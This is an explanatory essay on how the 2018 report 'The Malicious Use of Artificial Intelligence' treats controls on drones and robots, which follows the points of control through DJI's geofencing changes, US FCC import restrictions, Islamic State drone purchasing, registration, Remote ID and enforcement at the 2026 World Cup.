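# Controls on drones, robots and their software in the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

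## What the 2018 report said about attacks with drones and robots

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm, and on what might prevent it. One part covers physical attacks, such as those with a hacked service robot or a small drone carrying a bomb. Brundage and colleagues use the term "point of control" for each place between the factory and the user where someone could make such an attack harder, and they go through these in turn.

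The report's 26 authors came from 14 institutions, according to Cussins's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018). These included two research centres on large-scale risks, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The AI developer OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, were also among them.

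The report grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop that Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then discussed how attacks might happen and how to defend against them. A smaller group returned the next day and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable. Researchers on drones and autonomous weapons took part, but the list of participants includes nobody from a drone maker, a retailer or an aviation authority, which may be why the report's passages on those groups are so short.

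"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, so its forecast runs to about 2023. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too quickly. The report uses "drone" to mean an unmanned flying robot, whether or not it can make its own decisions. "Robot" is a wider term that includes driverless cars and cleaning machines. The attackers who matter most for the points of control are non-state actors, meaning people or groups that act for no government, such as terrorist groups, cartels and lone individuals.

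### How AI makes a physical attack easier

Brundage and colleagues argued that drones and robots were already a threat without AI, and that AI would magnify it. By 2018 anyone could fit a cheap hobbyist drone with an explosive payload, and the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with manually piloted drones. A precise strike from far away used to require something like a cruise missile, which only states could afford. Drones and robots were also spreading quickly. Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones with the Federal Aviation Administration, and many robots were generic enough to adapt to almost any purpose.

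"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" says that AI would lift the limit on how many machines one person can direct. Software can choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, which no team of people could do, and copies of a program that flies one drone can fly a hundred. An autonomous machine also needs no radio link to a pilot, so it can keep operating underwater or where a defender is jamming signals.

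Autonomy also replaces skill. Drones a decade earlier were unstable and hard to fly, but by 2018 they stabilised themselves. Another example was a long-range rifle that aims itself. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that software would spread more easily than hardware, because an attacker has to obtain a drone, whereas open-source code for recognising faces, navigating and coordinating groups of machines was already easy to find. Researchers could not simply avoid producing dangerous software, because the technology is "dual-use", and an autonomous drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

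An attacker who sends a machine also need not be at the scene, which makes the attack harder to trace. In one invented scenario, the police follow a bomb-carrying cleaning robot back to a shop and get no further. The attacker need not look at the victim either. Military drone pilots frequently develop post-traumatic stress even though they sit far from their targets, and the report inferred that removing people further still could make more of them willing to attack. This inference looks like the weakest step in the argument, because stress after a killing is poor evidence of reluctance before it. The report also predicted that some of the most worrying attacks would come from people whose preferences lie far outside the normal range, and such people may have little reluctance to begin with.

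An attacker can also take over someone else's robot. The report cited evidence that people trust mobile robots more than they should, and noted that where one server runs many robots, a single intrusion could make them all fail at once. Checks on buyers don't prevent these attacks, because the buyer isn't the attacker.

Some of this has since happened, mostly in war. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described semi-autonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and cited a United Nations figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year. Humans remained in control "for now", though very remotely. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), campaigners say that fully autonomous weapons have already been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. Battlefield use is good evidence of what the machines can do, but much weaker evidence of what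 a lone attacker could do in a city at peace, without an army's budget or workshops.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicts that defences will lag behind these attacks, leaving "an extended risk period" in which fully preventing physical attacks with AI would be difficult. On the internet, a few large companies can protect nearly everyone. When Google improves its spam filter, for example, all its users benefit. Nobody can do the same in the physical world, because an attack can come anywhere and a device that stops drones protects only the place where it stands. The report also considers the supply chain because, if most targets will stay unguarded, the remaining option is to make the weapons harder to get or use.

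### The seven points of control

The report lists hardware manufacturers first because there were so few of them. One company, DJI, held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, so a rule that bound a handful of firms would cover most of the machines. The report said it might be feasible to require these firms to make their products harder to hack or tamper with, which would raise the skill or money an attacker needs. But it also said that the market might spread across more manufacturers as businesses found more uses for drones, which would make controls on manufacturers less useful.

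Hardware distributors are more numerous and so harder to supervise, but their sales could still be restricted. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" compares possible limits on selling potentially lethal drones with the limits on selling guns or the ingredients of illegal drugs. It describes this kind of control as much more feasible for hardware than for software.

The software supply chain is hard to control because much of what an attacker would want is open source, free for anyone to copy and change. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes one exception, the large AI model that a company keeps on its own computers and offers as an online service. The report calls this arrangement central access.

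The report listed measures for robot users that were already in force: registration, which enters a machine or its owner in an official record; training for pilots; and no-fly zones in the drone's software, now usually called geofencing. It added that many robots that could hurt people are not drones, and that registration rules covered only some kinds of robot.

The other three headings are governments, physical defences and payload control.

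### Arms control

The heading "Governments" covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision, and the discussion of them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. It doesn't cover aviation law or policing. The 2018 report described a strong ban as unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it, but described it as plausible that norms would develop and later support firmer rules. The US Department of Defense had already laid some groundwork with a directive on autonomy in weapons and a Law of War Manual that gave humans primary responsibility for attacks.

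The pessimistic half of that forecast has held for more than eight years. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). But the convention decides by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three on the last morning the draft contained neither. Stanciuc reported that the 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with a group of government experts to report back in 2028. It is still unclear whether the result will be legally binding.

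Brundage and colleagues called arms control discussions critical but said that they were "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors from conducting attacks". This second doubt about their own list is hard to answer, because treaties bind states, not terrorists. The Geneva talks also don't deal with weapons like a consumer drone with a human pilot and a home-made bomb.

A treaty might help indirectly. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told NPR that autonomous weapons were likely to proliferate because individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build them. Limits on armies would shrink the supply to the extent that these groups buy or capture weapons made for armies, but would not affect the weapons they build themselves.

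### Physical defences and payload control

Physical defences are the last resort when every other control has failed. The authors listed radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), sound and image recognition as ways to detect a drone. A defender can then intercept it, or can rely on nets and reinforced structures. The US Department of Defense had recently launched a major programme against drones and had tested lasers and nets intended to stop those used by the Islamic State. In 2018, the authors judged these defences incomplete and expensive, and many of them needed staff to operate. An airport can pay for such defences, but a crowded square usually has no owner willing to do so.

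The most useful idea in this passage for someone designing a defence is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of mounting it. If a defender spends $20,000 to bring down a $1,000 drone, the ratio is 20 to 1. A defender could tolerate that once, but would be ruined by a thousand such attacks, which automation makes conceivable. A system that performs well against a single drone in a trial may therefore still be useless as a policy. The report described possible drones that could catch other drones and bring them down without violence, but said that these too might be prohibitively expensive. It suggested that detecting and interrupting attacks early might cost less than equipping large numbers of places with defences.

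"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicts that organisations with the most to lose will tend to buy protection first, so the largest-scale harm, such as an attack on a facility for weapons of mass destruction, is also the least likely. Poor states, small firms and private individuals will be left exposed until protection becomes cheap or comes built into ordinary products.

An attacker who wants to drop something dangerous from a drone needs both the drone and the payload, and payload control restricts access to the payload. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" expressed more confidence in this control than in any other on its list. It said that developed countries generally had long-lasting and "reasonably effective" systems for restricting access to potentially explosive materials, and that some were adding restrictions on acids after a run of acid attacks.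 It also said that security services foil many plots, including some in which the plotters are trying to buy dangerous materials, and that AI was expected to help those services analyse intercepted signals and track suspects.

This control has a practical advantage over the first four because it works the same way regardless of who made the drone or what software it runs. But it does less where explosives are not hard to get. The report's claim was about developed countries, whereas the Islamic State was fighting a war. The control also wouldn't stop someone from flying a drone into an airliner, which requires no payload.

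### How firmly the authors spoke

None of the seven points of control is among the report's four recommendations, which are that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and that everyone bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The wording on drones is cautious throughout. According to the report, minimum standards for manufacturers "might" be feasible, and it is "conceivable" that action by shops would reduce some risks. The report describes registration and no-fly zones as measures that countries and companies were already taking, but doesn't assess whether they worked against a deliberate attacker.

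Brundage and colleagues explained this caution by calling their work exploratory. They said they mainly wanted to point out areas for further study, since highly specific proposals might not be viable. That is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Their section on physical security concludes that weak defences make it necessary to consider measures in the robot supply chain, yet their agenda for further research hardly returns to that chain. It clearly returns only to the software link, through central access.

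The University of Cambridge's publicity at the time, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, presented the report as a "clarion call" and warned of commercial drones becoming "face-targeting missiles", whereas the report had said that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Cussins took the cleaning-robot story as a reason to consider registering robots, which the report had not proposed. Drones are less prominent in at least one major later assessment of AI misuse, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It summarises malicious uses under scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, with no heading for drones or robots, although its subject, general-purpose AI, is narrower.

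"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes significant uncertainty about the effect of any single measure to restrict access. It says that attackers with enough money and determination could be expected to get restricted AI code through espionage, but that a combination of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

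## Limits that manufacturers build into drones and robots

The Chinese company DJI had about 70% of the world's consumer drone market in 2018 and seems to have an even larger share now. In January 2025, Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cited an estimate of 90%, though the two figures may not count the same products. DJI's position is weaker in some markets, and Razdan (2026), in *Is the US banning drones from China*, put its share of commercial drones in the United States at more than half. Still, the worldwide consumer market shows little sign of becoming less concentrated, which the 2018 report described as possible, so a limit that DJI builds into its products applies to most consumer drones.

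Most of the limits that manufacturers have built in are based on location. A drone can measure its position far more easily than it can determine its pilot's intentions.

### How geofencing works

Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, described how DJI's drones compare their GPS position with a map of closed areas such as airports, prisons and power plants. The app warns the pilot when the drone is in or near one, and the drone won't enter it. According to Hunterbrook Media, a drone inside one of the strictest zones could not take off, and a drone that reached the edge slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed by itself, and the pilot could move it only horizontally on the way down.

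Some people have good reasons to fly in closed areas. An airline, for example, might want to inspect its own aircraft with a drone. In 2015 DJI therefore let users unlock some of these areas after verifying their accounts with a phone number and a credit card. This check identifies the pilot but doesn't establish whether the pilot has permission to fly there, so it mainly deters people who would mind being traced.

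Maps also go out of date when a forest fire or a stadium event briefly closes the surrounding airspace at short notice. In 2015 DJI added these temporary restrictions with the help of AirMap, a company that sold airspace data. The drone then had to receive the new data before each flight. A designer has to decide whether a drone without the latest data can still take off. A drone flying on an old map will miss the newest restrictions, but grounding it makes it useless to a rescue team in a valley with no signal.

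The US government never required any of this. In 2015, after drones flew close to airliners at John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the country. The bill stalled, and Leswing thought this might not matter because the industry seemed to want to solve the problem itself. Nearly ten years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers".

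Modified software can remove limits of this kind.

### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few rules for small drones. In 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, it used the system to stop flights around Washington. In January 2024, DJI began to stop blocking flights. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the first countries included the United Kingdom, Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the United States, since 13 January 2025, pilots who fly a DJI drone to the edge of a closed area get an alert and can carry on.

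DJI gave several reasons for the change in its announcement. Aviation authorities now publish official maps, so it replaced its own with the FAA's. Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight, makes it easier to find a pilot who breaks the rules. DJI also said the change returned control to operators, who bear the final responsibility under aviation law.

Some people suspected another motive. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, noted that the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection. It had already been making the same change in Europe for a year, which supports the denial.

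Official maps are a good reason for DJI to stop drawing its own, but not to stop blocking flights, since it could block them using the FAA's map just as easily. Remote ID is a better argument for ending the blocks, although the signal helps the authorities find a pilot who has already flown where they shouldn't. Hunterbrook Media warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now have to buy their own defences against drones. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund and named companies that sell such defences, though it said that the fund held no related positions at the time. The warning is sound, because DJI had been providing some protection to every site on its map at almost no cost to the sites.

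Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, objected to the change, saying there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made aviation safer. DJI's announcement does not include a count of incursions before and after the change in Europe, which would test his claim. From January to June 2024, DJI's drones still blocked flights in Estonia and Finland but only warned pilots in Germany and France, so a researcher could compare reports from airports in the two groups. A simple count over time would be weaker evidence, because the number of drones and the rules on identifying them were also changing.

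DJI and Schulman were mostly arguing about careless pilots. DJI's stated purpose in 2013 was to stop people from flying into restricted airspace "unintentionally", and another of its posts is titled "DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool". A block stops careless pilots much more reliably than a warning, which works only if the pilot reads it and cares. Someone planning an attack will ignore a warning, so replacing blocks with warnings removed whatever protection the blocks had given against attackers using unmodified drones.

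### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI removed its geofencing blocks in the United States, a small DJI drone hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft working on the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision destroyed the drone and damaged the aircraft's wing, which put the aircraft out of service for a time. The blocks were still in place and did not prevent the collision, though Hunterbrook Media used it to illustrate the danger of a drone without geofencing.

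There are two explanations for this. Hunterbrook Media said that the FAA had closed the airspace, but that a DJI drone received new closures only if it was connected to the internet before the flight. Moore, who dates the collision to 8 January, wrote that the aircraft's path that day seemed to lie outside the closed airspace. If he is right, geofencing may have been irrelevant, because there was no boundary at that spot to stop the drone. In both accounts the problem was the map of closed airspace, but in Moore's, faster updates would not have helped, because the closed area was too small.

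This was carelessness rather than an attack. The pilot had sent the drone towards the fire to look at the damage, lost sight of it, and later pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. Moore adds that US law forbids using a drone to interfere with firefighting whether or not the airspace is closed, so the pilot had a legal duty that the software did not account for.

The accident is also relevant to deliberate attacks, because many likely targets are also temporary. Rallies and street festivals, for example, don't appear on permanent maps. Geofencing can protect them only if an official closes the airspace in time and the drone has received the update.

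### Could built-in limits stop an attacker?

Kreps (2021) argued in *Democratizing Harm*, a report for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that governments should work with manufacturers to build limits into drones as a defence against non-state actors. She considered AI too widespread to ban and shared the 2018 report's doubt that treaties would stop such groups. Restrictions in the hardware or software could, for example, keep a drone out of a military base or the grounds of a national leader's home.

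Her evidence is a good reason to pay attention to ordinary commercial drones. In Mosul, the Islamic State used small quadcopters costing about $650 each to fly about 300 missions in one month, a third of them armed strikes. She also cited a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state actors.

But 433 of those attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa, many of them in wars. Her proposal fits wars poorly because a stored map protects only places listed in advance, and soldiers and front lines move. It fits better with another of her cases, the drone attack on the Iraqi prime minister's residence in November 2021, because a residence has a fixed address. Even there, a limit would have helped only if the drone's manufacturer had built one in and the attackers had not disabled it. Kreps argues that bans on AI will fail because anyone can get and adapt the software. Limits that exist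 only in software are weaker for the same reason.

Built-in limits therefore look most useful for protecting fixed, well-known places from people who buy a drone and fly it without modifying it. This is narrower than Kreps hoped, but it still has some value, since the 2018 report also expected controls to work mainly on less capable attackers. Her proposal is also further from adoption now than when she made it. In 2021 the largest manufacturer already did much of what she asked for, but it has since stopped in Europe and the United States.

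### Promises not to arm ground robots

Geofencing is of little use for a robot inside a building, where satellite signals are poor and the target may be a person in the next room. Makers of these robots have instead made promises about their business practices. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other firms (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree) published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and look into technical features that might reduce the risk.

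The pledge covers only the firms that signed it, and nobody can enforce it against them. Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot had appeared at a trade show with a rifle mounted on it, did not sign. The pledge also doesn't cover customers who buy a robot and attach a weapon themselves. The firms promised to explore technical features, which is the closest the pledge comes to a robot that refuses harmful uses, but they did not promise to build them.

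A law could also apply to customers. A 2023 Massachusetts bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, proposed to ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots and drones, with exceptions that included the military. Few such rules seem to be in force. In June 2026, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was still urging towns, states and the federal government to act, and warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that little time was left. His main worry is the police, who are a different kind of user from the attackers in the 2018 report. A ban with a broad exception for the police would do little to address his concern, but it could still be effective against other users.

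### US restrictions on foreign-made drones

The United States has meanwhile put much heavier restrictions on drone makers, for mostly different reasons. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones and their main parts to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), listed equipment can't receive the agency's authorisation. Almost any product that emits radio signals needs this authorisation before it can be sold in the country, so the listing shuts out new models. It doesn't affect models the FCC had already approved, which shops could go on selling, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed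 Aircraft Systems*. The treatment is stricter for DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel, whose drones would stay on the list even if the companies moved production to the United States.

In January 2026 the FCC took off the list drones that the Pentagon had vetted and drones made in the United States with domestic parts worth more than 65% of the total cost (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft*, 2026). These exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but the FCC (2026) has since extended them by a year and also exempted toy drones. Other makers can apply for individual approval. They have to commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

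The government's stated reasons include attacks. Its security assessment says that criminals and terrorists have increased their use of drones as weapons, and it mentions the football World Cup and the Olympics as possible targets. But most of the assessment is about foreign spying, stolen data and American dependence on foreign factories, and the rule follows from those concerns. It depends on where a drone was made, regardless of who is buying it or what limits are built into it, and a terrorist can misuse an American drone just as well.

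One warning in the assessment is that a foreign manufacturer could disable its drones "at will via software updates". DJI used the same kind of access for geofencing, to add closed areas to drones that people already owned and later to turn the blocks into warnings. A government that wants manufacturers to keep limits up to date has to let them keep some control over drones they have sold, and the US government does not trust a Chinese company with that control.

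In July 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and stop the import and sale of some models it had already approved. The first proposal, on 17 July, covered products from nine companies. The lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht stressed in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) that owners could still fly the drones they already had. On 21 July, the FCC (2026) proposed to do the same for foreign drones that it called "military-grade". A drone would count as military-grade if it met any one of seven criteria, such as weighing 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more at take-off, carrying a thermal camera, or flying in a coordinated swarm.

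This second proposal is closer to the concerns of the 2018 report because it looks at what a drone can do. The FCC argued that swarms can overwhelm defences, which Brundage and colleagues had also feared. But the proposal exempts American drones with the same abilities, so it would do little to stop a determined buyer from getting them. It would also leave out a small foreign drone with an ordinary camera, although the Islamic State used small, cheap quadcopters in Mosul. And it would affect many harmless users. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, pointed out that search-and-rescue teams and firefighters depend on thermal cameras, and that the swarm criterion covers drones built for light shows. Razdan reported that more than 3,000 Americans, including a fire chief in Virginia, had asked regulators not to restrict drones they relied on.

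On 1 December 2026 Timm still described the military-grade rules as proposed. Public comments were due by 31 August on the first proposal and by 2 September on the second, according to Akin's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing*. ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) reported that DJI had sued in February over the original import ban.

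On 28 July 2026, the FCC also added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", a category of ground robots, to the list. Quartz's *FCC bans foreign humanoid robot imports* (2026) reported that this covers new models of humanoid and four-legged robots, a market that China dominates. The stated worries were again supply chains and remote hijacking. Someone who wants to arm a robot can still buy an American one or an older Chinese model.

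These rules could break up the concentrated market that made manufacturers a promising point of control, but probably slowly. Older DJI models remain on sale in the United States, and the FCC has no authority over sales elsewhere. Some of the new competitors may also be selling DJI drones under other names. *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) reported that the FCC was looking into several companies suspected of this. A limit that DJI built into its hardware would still apply to those drones, even if a law that named only DJI did not.

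If American firms do take over their home market, more companies will have to build in a limit before it covers most drones, as the 2018 report warned. But those companies will also be easier to regulate, and the history of geofencing suggests that this could matter more than how many there are. DJI was so dominant that it could protect thousands of places by itself, and could also end that protection by itself. A government that relies on goodwill is better off with one large manufacturer, but if it is prepared to pass a law, it can regulate twenty within its jurisdiction. The United States is bringing production under its jurisdiction, but its import rules are no substitute for a law on geofencing.

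## Controls on sale and registration of owners

A limit that a manufacturer builds into a drone applies to every buyer, but a shop can refuse individual buyers or at least record their names. Brundage and colleagues compared possible limits on selling dangerous drones with those on guns and the ingredients of illegal drugs, though they admitted that drones have many more sellers than makers.

Rules for selling drones could follow those for guns or those for chemicals used to make drugs. A licensed gun dealer in the United States checks whether the law bars the buyer from owning a gun, and records the buyer's name with the gun's serial number. A seller of drug-making chemicals must watch for odd orders, such as a large quantity for a customer with no obvious use for it. Background checks would stop few drone buyers, because hardly anyone has lost the right to own a drone. Watching for odd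 orders and recording serial numbers look more promising, and the Islamic State's drone purchases are a good test of both.

### How the Islamic State bought its drones

In *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, Rassler (2018) found that the Islamic State had bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

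US prosecutors filed a list of purchases in the case of a Maryland man whom the Islamic State had paid to carry out an attack. The main buyer on the list was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi member of the group who had run technology companies in Wales. Between October 2014 and August 2015, he and his associates used company names and the names of invented people to buy drone parts, rocket parts and surveillance-detection equipment from at least nine companies.

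The other set came from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones and later published the study *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020). Its field teams photograph captured equipment along with any serial or batch number. The organisation then asks the manufacturer who bought the item, and asks each buyer in turn until one has no record. It had traced nine of the group's drones to seven sellers, none of which was on the prosecutors' list. Rassler thought the group might have had several purchasing networks or changed suppliers over time. Either way, investigators who watched only Sujan's suppliers would have missed the others.

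Several of Sujan's orders should have looked strange. On 24 March 2015 one company accepted 12 orders from him, some under different names, for the same batch of drone parts. The orders totalled more than $16,000, and all were for delivery to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that the Islamic State controlled. Another company sent $18,000 worth of motorised camera mounts to Cardiff but received payment from Istanbul. About a month later, the customer told the company he expected to order 20 to 50 more. Rassler noted that these purchases appear to have been legal, so a seller who checked only whether the sale was allowed would have had no reason to refuse.

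Two of the orders failed. One company cancelled a sale of ten devices for finding hidden GPS trackers because the delivery address didn't match the one on the payment account. Turkish authorities stopped a package of ten flight computers for model rockets, which went back to the seller. The address check looks like an ordinary precaution against payment fraud, which suggests that a cheap, routine check can stop some of these orders without anyone recognising the buyer as a terrorist. But the same company had shipped three of the devices to Şanlıurfa a month earlier, and the cancellation stopped only one order.

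### Which sellers could have noticed

Conflict Armament Research then interviewed suppliers and buyers, compared their accounts with sales, customs and company records, and drew up a list of warning signs. For example, a small mobile phone shop in Şanlıurfa had ordered six tonnes of aluminium paste, which manufacturers use in paint and the Islamic State used in explosives. One of Sujan's companies, which supplied restaurants with electronic tills, bought a small jet engine and had it sent to the same phone shop. A car-hire firm in Istanbul paid for another company's tracking equipment. The investigators stressed that none of these signs is proof on its own, and they did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. But some suppliers had become suspicious of one front company and ended their contracts with it early.

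In most of these cases, only the national or regional distributor could notice the unusual buyer, because the manufacturer had sold to the distributor and knew nothing about the next sale. This partly answers the concern in the 2018 report about the number of sellers, since the sellers are the ones with information about the buyers.

Most of the warning signs involve large orders or orders that don't fit the customer's business, and neither is likely when someone buys a single drone. Conflict Armament Research found that many of the Islamic State's quadcopters came from retail purchases in scattered places, whereas a few bulk buyers had obtained the chemicals. In August 2016, for instance, a distributor in Singapore sold 150 quadcopters to a company in Dubai, which said it sold them one at a time, for cash, through a small electronics shop. One turned up in Iraq, but the investigators could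 not trace it beyond the shop, which had kept no record of its customers or the serial numbers they bought.

An alert shop assistant would probably have noticed nothing wrong with that sale, but a written record of names and serial numbers would have given the investigators someone to look for. For whole drones, keeping records seems more useful than watching for suspicious customers, while for parts and wholesale orders both are useful. Records are also easy to improve. The distributor of the aluminium paste could not match its sales to particular batches in 2015, but started doing so after the investigators contacted it.

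### A duty to report suspicious purchases

The European Union already requires this kind of attention from sellers of explosives ingredients. Since February 2021, Regulation 2019/1148 has required shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of listed chemicals within 24 hours. A purchase may be suspicious if, for example, the customer can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, won't prove their identity or insists on an unusual way of paying. For the most dangerous chemicals, sellers must also check the identity and trade of business customers and keep the details for 18 months.

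These reasons resemble the warning signs that Conflict Armament Research found. If a similar rule had applied to drone parts in 2015, the seller who received 12 matching orders in a day would probably have had to report them. The company that cancelled Sujan's order might also have had to report it, and the police could then have looked for his other purchases.

Turkey tightened its rules on high-nitrate fertiliser, which is easy to turn into explosives, while the Islamic State was still buying it. In October 2015 the government required distributors to identify their buyers more carefully and send sales records to the authorities. In June 2016, after a series of car bombings, it suspended all domestic sales of the fertiliser. Farmers could still use weaker fertilisers, but film crews and surveyors have no such substitute for drones, so a government would find it much harder to suspend drone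 sales.

No country appears to have placed a similar reporting duty on drone sellers. The EU's product rules require distributors to check that a drone has the right labels and instructions, but not to check who is buying it. There is a reasonable case against a duty on ordinary shops, because "for fun" is a good enough reason to buy a drone. Staff would have little basis for suspicion and would report either almost nobody or far too many people. The case for a duty on wholesalers and parts suppliers is much stronger, because their customers' orders are large enough to look unusual.

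### Who has to register

Registration relies on owners to supply their own information. In the United States, people must register with the FAA before flying a drone outdoors if it weighs more than 250 grams. They give their name, address and contact details. A recreational pilot receives one number to put on all of their drones, but a business must register each drone separately.

The 2018 report's figure of more than 670,000 registered drones covered 2016 and 2017. By December 2024 the total had passed 1 million, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). The actual number of drones is probably higher, since a recreational pilot can use one registration number for several drones.

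The EU and the United Kingdom register the person or organisation responsible for a drone, not the drone. The EU requires this for drones of 250 grams or more, and for lighter drones with a camera unless they are toys. Since January 2026, the UK has required it from 100 grams for drones with a camera and from 250 grams for the rest. China registers each drone under its owner's real name, and since January 2024 this has included the lightest models. A weight threshold makes sense for limiting harm from accidents, because lighter drones do less damage when they fall, but it is less suited to preventing spying or scouting, which may be why the EU and UK rules also take cameras into account.

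A manufacturer can also make registration harder to skip. In 2017 DJI announced that owners would have to log in and activate their drones, and that an unactivated drone would lose its live video and fly no further than 50 metres from the pilot. Rassler described this as a kind of registration. Activation had left useful traces even before then. One of the captured drones came from an Indian website in August 2016, appeared to be activated in Britain that November, and turned up in Tal Afar in Iraq soon afterwards. But Rassler warned that the user might have disguised the location, so investigators could learn from the trace when someone had prepared the drone, but not necessarily where.

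### How Remote ID connects a flight to an owner

Remote ID requires a drone to broadcast an identifying number by short-range radio, because nobody on the ground can read a number on the side of a drone 100 metres up. The drone also broadcasts its position, height and speed. In the United States, it must add the pilot's position or, with some add-on devices, its take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal, but only the FAA and the agencies it authorises can look up the owner's name.

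The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. The EU has required a similar signal on most new drones since January 2024. The UK began requiring one on new models in 2026 and plans to extend the requirement to many older and home-built drones in 2028. China also requires small drones to broadcast their identity.

The Remote ID signal is useful only if someone can read it. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had few resources to help them. GAO also reported that finding the pilot was one of the biggest problems for police. Remote ID provides the information needed to do this, but local forces might not have the equipment to receive it. In an earlier audit, FAA inspectors had told GAO that they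 depended on the police for information about unsafe flights and struggled to get it.

GAO recommended that the FAA give police better guidance. In January 2026, GAO still listed a recommendation about a Homeland Security app for police as open. These findings weaken DJI's argument that Remote ID made its geofencing blocks less necessary.

### Enforcement at the 2026 World Cup

The football World Cup in June and July 2026 was a much larger test. The FAA closed the airspace around stadiums, fan events and team hotels in 11 American cities with nearly 250 temporary restrictions. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reported that the FBI had detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the closed areas. Citizen Digital's *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* also reported several arrests.

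Few of the pilots seem to have meant any harm. One man charged by prosecutors, a 26-year-old, had been trying to film a church in Houston, Skores reported in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (2026). In Kansas City, Ana Healander of Airspace Link, whose software the city used to track drones, said that many pilots hadn't checked for restrictions. "Genuinely unauthorized, high-risk activity was a small slice of the total," she told The Drone Girl in *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026). Healander's company sells software for telling harmless drones from dangerous ones, so she has a reason to stress how many are harmless. But Alexei Hoffman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, also wrote in *Playbook or Rental* that very few of the first 500 seizures involved malicious pilots.

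Sorting drones matters because officials have little time to respond. They told Hoffman's think tank or said publicly that they had roughly 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do.

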